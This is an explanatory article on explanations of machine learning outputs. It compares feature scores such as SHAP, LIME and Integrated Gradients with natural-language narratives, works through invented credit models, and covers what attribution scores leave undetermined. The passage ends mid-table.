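# Feature scores and natural-language accounts as units of explanation for machine learning outputs

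## What is an explanation of a model output made of?

An explanation of a machine learning output is an account of why a model gave that output for that input. A loan applicant may want one to learn what counted against her, and a developer may want one to find the source of an error. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some explanations are numbers attached to parts of the input, known as feature scores or feature attributions, and others are sentences. The units of an explanation are the smallest pieces that are each a claim about the model, such as one score or one sentence.

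### One loan application, explained three ways

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give a compact example from consumer credit. They trained a random forest (a set of decision trees whose verdicts the model averages) on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans, to sort applicants into good and bad credit risks. It is a mediocre predictor, with an AUC of 0.67 on loans it had not seen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. One applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants 3,632 euros for a car. The model predicted good credit risk. SHAP, a widely used scoring method, then produced these numbers, where plus means a push towards bad risk:

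| Feature | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 EUR | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rent | −0.04 |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

(The caption over the example speaks of a high-risk prediction, but both of the texts that go with it, and the balance of the scores, point to good risk.)

The next version puts the table into sentences, one per feature, each with its rank and score. Cedro and Martens call this an XAI Description. In their last version, an XAI Narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, which pushes it towards bad risk. The applicant's age then moves the assessment back towards good risk, her being a renter moves it further, and the car and her sex add a little in the same direction. "As a result", the favourable factors outweigh the amount.

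The claims in these three versions differ. The score for age means that, relative to some reference, this applicant's age moved the model's output by 0.12 towards good risk. The five scores sum to −0.09, so together these features also moved the output towards good risk. The scores don't show whether age would have mattered as much for a bigger loan, or whether the model used one feature before another.

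The description adds a ranking that readers could have worked out themselves, but it doesn't explain what plus and minus mean. Someone who reads that the model predicts good credit risk and that credit amount contributed +0.13 will probably think the amount counted in the applicant's favour, when it was the only item on the list that counted against her.

The narrative gets the directions right. The scores also support one of its connecting claims, since the four negative scores add up to −0.22, which outweighs +0.13. They don't support its sequence, in which the model starts with the credit amount and then considers age. A random forest has no such sequence, because each tree tests whichever features its own branches contain and the forest averages the results. So the narrative adds claims about the model, and the scores support only some of them. Cedro and Martens see linking the features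 as the purpose of a narrative. In their view, a list shows people what influenced a prediction, and a narrative explains why.

All three versions describe the model, not the world outside it. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the same data, the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and the amounts are transformed values in Deutsche Mark, not euros. The column behind "sex" gives single men and non-single women the same code, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. The −0.03 for "female" may still be a correct report of how the forest used that column, but it is not evidence about women as borrowers.

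### Basic terms

A model here is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*. The features are the parts of the input, *x₁* to *x_d*. In the credit data they are columns such as age. In a text they are usually tokens (words or pieces of words), and in an image they are pixels.

Every score is measured against a baseline, *x′*. Most methods divide the difference *f(x) − f(x′)* among the features, but they calculate each feature's share differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common baselines, including an input of all zeros, the average of the data, draws from the training set, and a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice matters a lot, because it can change the scores even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the average output over the reference data were a 0.50 probability of bad risk,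 the five scores above would bring it down to 0.41, with the remaining features still to count. If the baseline were instead one other applicant who is also 22, the same woman's age would score exactly zero, because their ages don't differ. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, such as the same application with an age of 45, used to test whether the model's output changes. A feature's score does not, in general, predict the result of such a test. The −0.12 for age is a share of the gap between this applicant and the baseline, so the output would not necessarily rise by 0.12 if she were 45. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish a feature's score from the effect of intervening on that feature, and they count confusing the two among the main sources of misreading.

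Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), distinguishes local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour in general. A linear model shows most simply how the two are related. Its output is *a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + k_nx_n*. The coefficient *k₁* is global because it is the same for every applicant, while *k₁(x₁ − x′₁)* is local because it is the feature's contribution for one applicant, measured from the baseline *x′₁*. A random forest has no such coefficients, so its scores have to come from a separate analysis after training, called post-hoc analysis. Two applicants of the same age can get different scores for age, because the trees may treat age differently depending on the size of the loan.

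### Source, pieces and format

A developer can choose separately where an explanation's evidence comes from, what pieces to divide it into, and whether to show it as numbers or words. Sorting explanations into numbers and words treats these three choices as one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, make nearly the same distinctions when they write that explanations of language models "differ in their source, granularity, format, and intended use". *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) likewise treats format (feature weights, text, examples or visual displays) as separate from the method that produced the explanation.

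Evidence for an explanation can come from changing the input and observing the effect on the output, which works on any model that accepts another input. With a language model, one can also ask it about its output. With a neural network, someone with access to its internals can read its activations, the lists of numbers it holds at each layer while processing an input.

It is hard to choose which units an explanation should score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a fact-checking case in which a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. A method that gives each token one score, *a₁* to *a_n*, might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Such a list cannot show that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence, though the verdict may depend on that match. To capture it, a method has to score pairs of tokens,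 with a number *a_ij* for each pair, or pairs of longer spans. Images raise a similar difficulty, since a single pixel means almost nothing to a person, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a study of the components that researchers extract from a language model's activations, argues more generally that scores can be accurate about the computation and still mean little to people if they are attached to the wrong units.

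The main kinds of explanation then fall out as follows.

| Kind | Source of the evidence | Pieces | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | the output's response to changes in the input | columns, tokens, spans, pixels | numbers |
| Verbalised scores | the same as for the scores underneath | the same features, sometimes with links between them | words |
| Self-explanation | the model's answer when asked for its reasons | sentences | words |
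| Chain of thought | what the model writes before it answers | reasoning steps | words |
| Activation description | an activation at one layer | sentences | words |

Verbalised scores are text that a template or a language model writes from a table of scores. The credit description and the credit narrative are both examples. Hong and Roth presented the same evidence in two different wordings. Either a program put the top-ranked sentences or tokens into a fixed template, or the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote them more fluently, with instructions to add nothing.

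According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a language model generates a self-explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how the answer came about. The paper also counts chain of thought as self-explanation. But a model that reasons before it answers takes in that reasoning as further input, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards.

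Activation descriptions are the newest of these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions more the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. A description concerns the model's internal state at one token, and showing that this state affected the output takes further work. Descriptions can also contain confabulations, which are fluent content that nothing in the input or the model supports. For example, when the input is a passage about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

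The scheme is mainly useful for identifying what differs between two explanations. The credit narrative has the same source as the credit scores but changes the wording and adds some links. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning differs from a table of scores in all these respects, so if people do better with one of them, it is hard to know why. A shared format can also hide a difference in source. If someone asked a language model to rate the importance of each word in a prompt from 0 to 10, the result would look just like a set of feature scores, but it would rest on the model's own account.

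### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the standard distinction for judging any of these explanations, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

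Cedro and Martens also passed the loan applicant's scores to a language model with a plain prompt and no sample explanations (in this run the fourth feature is the loan's duration instead of its purpose, still at −0.03). The resulting text includes the sentence "The applicant's young age also contributed to a higher risk classification." But age had scored −0.12, the strongest push towards lower risk. In the text, renting, the loan's duration and the applicant's sex are also given as reasons for higher risk, so a prediction of good risk is explained with five reasons for bad risk. Many readers would still accept the sentence about age, because a lender could plausibly be wary of a 22-year-old. Strictly, the text is unfaithful to the scores. The scores may also be unfaithful to the forest, so verbalised scores can go wrong at either step.

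Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it for the model's reasoning. Asking readers to rate explanations does not prevent this mistake, because readers who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to judge whether the explanation is faithful. Their ratings measure plausibility instead.

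A useful explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how the model decided, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Sun therefore treats utility as separate from the other two properties.

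Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the definition of faithfulness leaves open what claim a given explanation is supposed to express and which comparisons are relevant to that claim. They show that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

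### Two disputes

People who work on explanations disagree about which units are better. Cedro and Martens argue that explanations should be narratives, because lists of features leave readers to piece the story together themselves. The objection, as in the loan example, is that each link in a narrative is another claim that somebody has to support. Herrewijnen and colleagues take a middle position. They would use language models to put the output of more faithful methods into plain words, then verify the result. But feature scores are not a neutral starting point for this, because they depend so much on the baseline.

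They also disagree about whether any one unit can suit every kind of model. Arguments for a universal unit rely on methods that use only a model's inputs and output, which in principle apply equally to a tree-based credit-scoring model and a language model. Sun concludes that no single form of explanation is sufficient across all tasks. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, objects more specifically that feature scores have no fixed meaning once a model generates text. For example, a language model asked to translate "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir" one token at a time. A method can attribute "noir" to "black" in the prompt, or to "Le chien est", which the model had just written and also used to predict the next word. Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. The credit model doesn't raise this problem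 because it gives a single output and never uses that output as input.

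## How is a feature score computed, and what does it claim?

Model A, an invented credit model, shows where feature scores come from. It uses two features, steady income and low debt, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. For an applicant who has both, the output is 0.9 when both features are known, 0.4 when only the steady income is known, 0.3 when only the low debt is known, and 0.2 when neither is known.

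Together the two features raise the output by 0.7, but each one's contribution depends on which is added first. If steady income comes first, it adds 0.2 and low debt adds the remaining 0.5. If low debt comes first, it adds 0.1 and steady income adds 0.6. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, which gives each player their average contribution over all possible orders. By this rule, steady income scores (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, and low debt scores (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

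For a model with *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value function *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known, so the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the amount that *i* adds to that set. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always 1/2.

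The 0.4 is an average: learning about the steady income moves Model A's output by 0.2 or by 0.6, never by 0.4.

### Why divide it this way?

There are other ways to divide 0.7. The argument for Shapley's is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

| Property | Requirement | In Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the starting output | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.2 |
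| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output scores zero | A phone number that the model ignores would score 0 |
| Symmetry | Features that add the same amount to every set get equal scores | Doesn't apply, since alone they add 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, so are its scores | If a forest averages Model A with another tree, its scores are the averages of theirs |

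Sarpong and Commey explain why only one division is possible, and their argument can be shown on Model A. The model's output is a starting value of 0.2, plus 0.2 if income is known, plus 0.1 if debt is known, plus 0.4 if both are. Each part can be treated as a small model. Income gets all of its 0.2 and debt gets all of its 0.1, by dummy and completeness. The features are interchangeable in the last part, so each gets half of the 0.4, by symmetry and completeness. Linearity allows the parts to be added, which gives income 0.4 and debt 0.3. More than half of the 0.7 total is therefore a joint effect that neither feature has alone, and the two scores don't show this.

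Completeness is also called "efficiency" or "local accuracy". According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Without it, scores of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt might only show that income ranks above debt.

### SHAP and TreeSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned Shapley's rule into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It defines *v(S)* as the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The explanation is a small linear model, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … , where each *z* is 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it isn't. For Model A it is 0.2 + 0.4z₁ + 0.3z₂. This gives the correct output, 0.9, when both features are known. With income alone it gives 0.6, but the model's actual output is 0.4, so the explanation is not a substitute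 for the model.

Lundberg and Lee add a property called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, the feature's score must not fall.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires *v(S)* for every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets and fits the linear model to them by regression. They chose the regression weights so that a fit to all the sets would give the Shapley values exactly. Kernel SHAP works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs, but its scores are estimates.

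*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced TreeSHAP, a shortcut for computing exact scores for trees. Suppose Model A is a single decision tree fitted to 150 past applicants. The tree first tests for steady income. The 120 applicants without steady income all get an output of 0.15. Of the 30 with steady income, the 20 with high debt also get 0.15, and the 10 with low debt get 0.9.

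To find *v(S)*, the algorithm works down the tree. At each split, it follows the applicant's branch if the feature is known; otherwise it averages the results of both branches, weighted by how many of the 150 went each way. When only the income is known, it reaches the group of 30 and averages their outputs, which gives (20 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.9) / 30 = 0.4. When only the debt is known, it averages the two branches at the top of the tree, which gives 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.3.

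Repeating this for every set would still take far too long with many features. TreeSHAP instead tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reach each leaf, in a single pass. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the direct calculation takes at least twice as long with each added feature. An older shortcut, the Saabas method, uses only the order in which the tree makes its tests. It would give income 0.2 and debt 0.5. Lundberg and colleagues show that this method systematically undervalues features near the top of a tree.

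### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) came a year before SHAP. Its scores are the coefficients of a simple model that imitates the real one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random parts (5,000 copies in one of their timing tests).
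3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as its distance from the original grows.
5. Pick a small number of parts and fit a linear model to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

For Model A, LIME has only four versions of the applicant to try. If each switched-off feature halves a version's weight, the best fit is roughly 0.02, plus 0.47 when income is on and 0.37 when debt is on. These scores are higher than the Shapley values because the fit gives more weight to versions close to the real applicant, where the joint effect is strongest. They add up to 0.83 instead of 0.7, so completeness fails. If each switched-off feature cuts the weight to a quarter instead, the scores become 0.52 and 0.42. LIME doesn't determine which weighting is right, and Lundberg and Lee describe its choices as heuristic.

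The sampling is also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty this adds. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves note that if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, since the tone isn't in any particular patch. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

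### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks provide another kind of evidence, the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature increases slightly. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output isn't 0.

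Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In practice, a program moves from the baseline, such as a black image, to the input in equal steps. For each feature, it averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and using more steps if they don't.

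For *f* = x₁ × x₂, the output rises from 0 at a baseline of (0, 0) to 1 at an input of (1, 1), so the two feature scores should sum to 1. With four steps, each feature scores 0.625. The sum is 1.25, which means the steps are too coarse. With 20 steps, each feature scores 0.525, closer to the exact value of 0.5.

When Sarpong and Commey change only the baseline in this example, to (1, 0), they get scores of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Since x₁ no longer differs from its baseline value, x₂ gets all the credit.

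Integrated Gradients has all four properties in the table, with symmetry applied to features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. It can still disagree with Shapley values, because Shapley's proof only covers rules that treat each feature as fully present or fully absent. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients doesn't work on trees, because their outputs change in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

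### What the formula leaves open

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain and how to summarise each feature's influence. Shapley's formula determines only the last of these. It also requires a list of features chosen beforehand, and grouping them differently can change the scores.

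*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) lists three common ways of removing a feature for trees: replacing it with a fixed baseline value, replacing it with values from a background dataset and averaging the outputs, or using the branch averages stored in the tree, as above. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that branch averages are the most widely used because they are fast, even though they can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

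Suppose that 20 of the 120 applicants without steady income in Model A's data have low debt. Then 30 of the 150 applicants have steady income, 30 have low debt and 10 have both, so the two features are symmetric in the data. A second tree that tests debt first and income second can give every applicant the same output as Model A. But with branch averages, the second tree's scores are 0.3 for income and 0.4 for debt, the reverse of Model A's. Filling in missing values at random from the 150 applicants instead gives both features a score of 0.35 in both trees.

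This doesn't contradict the symmetry property, because the properties hold for the value function *v*, not directly for the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes this point generally, and argues that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason for choosing SHAP.

The main dispute is between marginal and conditional sampling. Marginal sampling draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. It can produce impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the scores then depend partly on how the model treats them. Conditional sampling avoids this problem by drawing only from cases that match the known features. However, it can give a score to a feature that the model never uses, because that feature carries information about features that the model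 does use.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model of mortality trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the features being explained, conditional sampling gave it a share of the credit, although it was not an input to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect, because an auditor might wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues consider it useful, because it can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through correlated features.

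They argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose, and they tested this in two settings. With a model of loan default, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal scores. This is expected because in a linear model a marginal score is the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is what the test measures. They also simulated a response to a cancer drug that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores found more of the 40, since they spread credit among correlated genes, including some that the model had dropped. So marginal sampling suits an applicant who wants to know about the bank's model, and conditional sampling suits a biologist who wants to know about the disease.

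The scores also depend on which output the developer chooses to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare three outputs of the same model: the log-odds (the weighted sum inside a logistic model), the probability and the final decision to accept or reject. Suppose an applicant is exactly average on both of two independent features. Both features score zero when the output is the log-odds. When the output is the decision, their formulas give scores of 0.24 and 0.09 for a model with an intercept of 1, coefficients of 1 and features with standard deviations of 2 and 1. These scores are positive because this applicant is certain to be accepted, while a random applicant has about a 67 per cent chance. Kumar and Chandran find that even the sign of a score and the top feature can differ between outputs.

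### The case for scores

Despite these choices, a score has the same definition for every applicant and reader once a developer has fixed and reported the settings. The word "important" in a written explanation has no such definition. This advantage depends on the reporting, for which Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist.

Scores can also be reproducible. TreeSHAP involves no random sampling, so the same trees, data and settings give the same numbers each time. Kernel SHAP and LIME are less reproducible because their results vary with the sample. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. With a background dataset of 5 million rows, Nadel and Wettenstein calculated scores for 3 million rows and 127 features in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor.

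Another advantage is that SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign a number to every feature, including those a writer might leave out because they are awkward or don't fit the account. LIME loses some of this coverage when it limits the number of parts in its explanation.

Finally, scores are precise enough to be proved wrong. Anyone with access to Model A's four outputs can check the 0.4 for income. If a bank reported 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the sum alone would expose the mistake. But such a check only confirms that the scores were calculated correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that with complete and linear methods, a positive score doesn't generally mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

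Even so, scores have helped developers find faults that were not apparent from accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test messages. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Sundararajan and colleagues also used scores to find a flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

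## What do feature scores leave undetermined?

Model B is another invented credit model with the same two features as Model A. In B, steady income adds 0.4 and low debt adds 0.3, whichever comes first.

| Known about the applicant | Output of Model A | Output of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Steady income only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Low debt only | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

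Models A and B both output 0.9 for an applicant, with Shapley values of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for debt, but the two features have a joint effect only in A. Suppose the lender accepts anyone above 0.5, and the applicant can no longer prove that her debt is low. She still gets the loan under model B, whose output drops to 0.6, but not under model A, whose output drops to 0.4. Subtracting the debt score from 0.9 gives 0.6, which is correct only for B, and the scores don't show which model the lender uses.

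Many different models share any given set of feature scores because an explanation contains fewer numbers than the model has outputs. A model with two features has four outputs to describe, but the explanation contains only three numbers, the starting value and two scores. With 20 features, there are more than a million outputs and only 21 numbers. The lost information includes things that applicants and developers often want to know.

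### Interaction scores

An obvious remedy is to report the missing number as well. The Shapley interaction index does this for a pair of features *i* and *j*. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a paper on computing such scores, gives the formula as

φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out both features. The second bracket is the extra amount that *i* adds when *j* is already known. With two features, only the empty set remains and its weight is 1. The index is therefore 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4 for Model A, and 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0 for Model B. A positive index means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they overlap. A model with outputs of 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 would also have scores of 0.4 and 0.3, but its index would be −0.4, because either feature is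 nearly enough by itself.

In a two-feature model, the starting value, the scores and the index together determine all four outputs. They determine less in larger models. Twenty features form 190 pairs, which is a lot to read, and there may also be joint effects among three or more features. The developer has to choose another formula to allocate those effects. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes three indices that allocate them differently. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns all the higher-order effects to the largest groups it scores, while the Faithful Shapley index uses the values that best approximate the model.

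*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) points out that even a correct interaction score can be ambiguous. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income and half have low debt, independently. Pia, who has both, applies to a lender that approves anyone with either. Quinn, who has a steady income but high debt, applies to a lender that approves only people with both. For each of them, steady income scores 0.125 and its interaction with debt scores −0.25. But Pia's income made no difference because her low debt was already enough for approval, while Quinn's made no difference because high debt ruled out approval. Only their debt scores differ, at +0.125 for Pia and −0.375 for Quinn.

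Oh's solution is to compare what a feature does alone with what it does in context. The method puts the applicant's value into randomly chosen background cases and measures the change in the model's output, then does the same after taking the value out of the applicant's own case. It also measures how much the remaining features change the output without that value. It averages these measurements and uses them to give each feature one of six labels: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (switched off by another feature) or reversed. Steady income is standalone in Model B but amplified in Model A, because there it adds 0.2 alone and 0.6 in context.

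Across eight real datasets and six model families, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The exact share depends on the cutoff below which the user ignores an effect, but the ambiguity between A and B is evidently common. On artificial functions with a known answer, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels were right for about three quarters of them. The labels don't name the other feature involved, and finding it takes a further search over pairs. Although the labels are words, each is defined as exactly as a score.

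### What a score implies about nearby inputs

People often want to know what would happen if one feature changed a little. An applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't, in general, answer these questions better than guessing.

They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user considers two possibilities, for instance that the output rises with income near the applicant's current income, or that it falls. She sees the scores and nothing else, and has to choose. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts "rises" when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when "falls" is true, each measured on the model that suits her worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. Always giving the same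 answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading the scores, the two figures can't add up to more than 1. (Linear here means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get if its part of the model stood alone.)

The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, as almost any training set does.
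2. The class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple bent line elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

When income is the only feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline data. If the applicant's output is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, her score is +0.2, whatever the slope at her income. One model's output can rise through 0.6 at her income while another's falls through 0.6, and adjusting both models at distant incomes can bring their averages to 0.4. Both models then give her the same score, but a raise would help her under one and hurt her under the other. The same problem arises with many features, because a rich model class includes models that respond to only one of them, and linearity extends the calculation to this case. Two models can also behave identically for everyone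 near this applicant but give her different scores because they differ at distant incomes.

A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the model is insensitive to the feature. The dummy property guarantees only the converse, that a feature the model ignores will score zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

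The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, which ordinary training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each and taking 20 test cases. To find the true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and ran the model again. They then used the scores to predict whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, which makes sense because they measure local behaviour. On images, every method was close to guessing. The networks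 were small, and individual pixels are poor features, but the tabular results are hard to dismiss.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. Their scores are *kᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)*, so dividing by the distance from the baseline recovers the coefficient, which determines how any change in the feature affects the output. The sign alone can still mislead, however. If a higher income always helps and the baseline is the average, an applicant who earns less than average has a negative income score, although a raise would improve her chances. A reader therefore has to know the baseline and do the division, but anyone with access to the model could read the coefficients directly.

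Decision trees need separate treatment because their outputs change in steps, unlike the bent lines in the theorem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower standard, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out at least some patterns of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't. SHAP values fail even this standard for trees of unlimited depth, because they depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give any finite group of other people any predictions, using tiny branches that avoid the applicant's feature values.

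Removing interactions doesn't help, since the result also holds for sums of single-feature trees. Limiting the depth helps because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so once it has to match enough other predictions, it can't be varied further. Günther and colleagues find that gradients, similarly, are informative only if the slope can't change arbitrarily fast. They suggest publishing such facts about the model alongside its explanations. This would help, although an explanation can be "informative" in their sense and still fall far short of letting someone predict what the model will do.

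The most effective response is to test the model directly instead of inferring its behaviour from feature scores. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would help an applicant can change the income on the application and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works whenever there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. If the output can't change faster than the feature, and it moves by at least 0.01 somewhere within a 0.05 range of the feature's values, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. A dozen random tries will then detect the change with a probability of about 93 per cent. The test never gives a false alarm, because a feature that has no effect can't produce a change. Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent, and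 the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

Querying the model fully answers a well-defined question about one or two features. But someone has to think of the question first, and applicants usually can't run the bank's model.

### Correlated features and retrained models

So far the model has stayed fixed. In practice developers retrain their models, and the scores can change even when the accuracy doesn't. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. They would like a ranking to be:

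- **faithful**, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do;
- **stable**, meaning that it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce;
- **complete**, meaning that it decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated features, training can produce two equally good models that score the pair in opposite orders. Suppose one model scores income above debt and the other scores debt above income. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking then keeps that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must put debt above income for the second model, which is a contradiction. The researchers also verified the proof in Lean, a language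 for computer-checked mathematics.

They then estimate how unequal the scores of two interchangeable features become within a single model, where ρ is the correlation between them:

| Model | Larger score divided by smaller | Reason |
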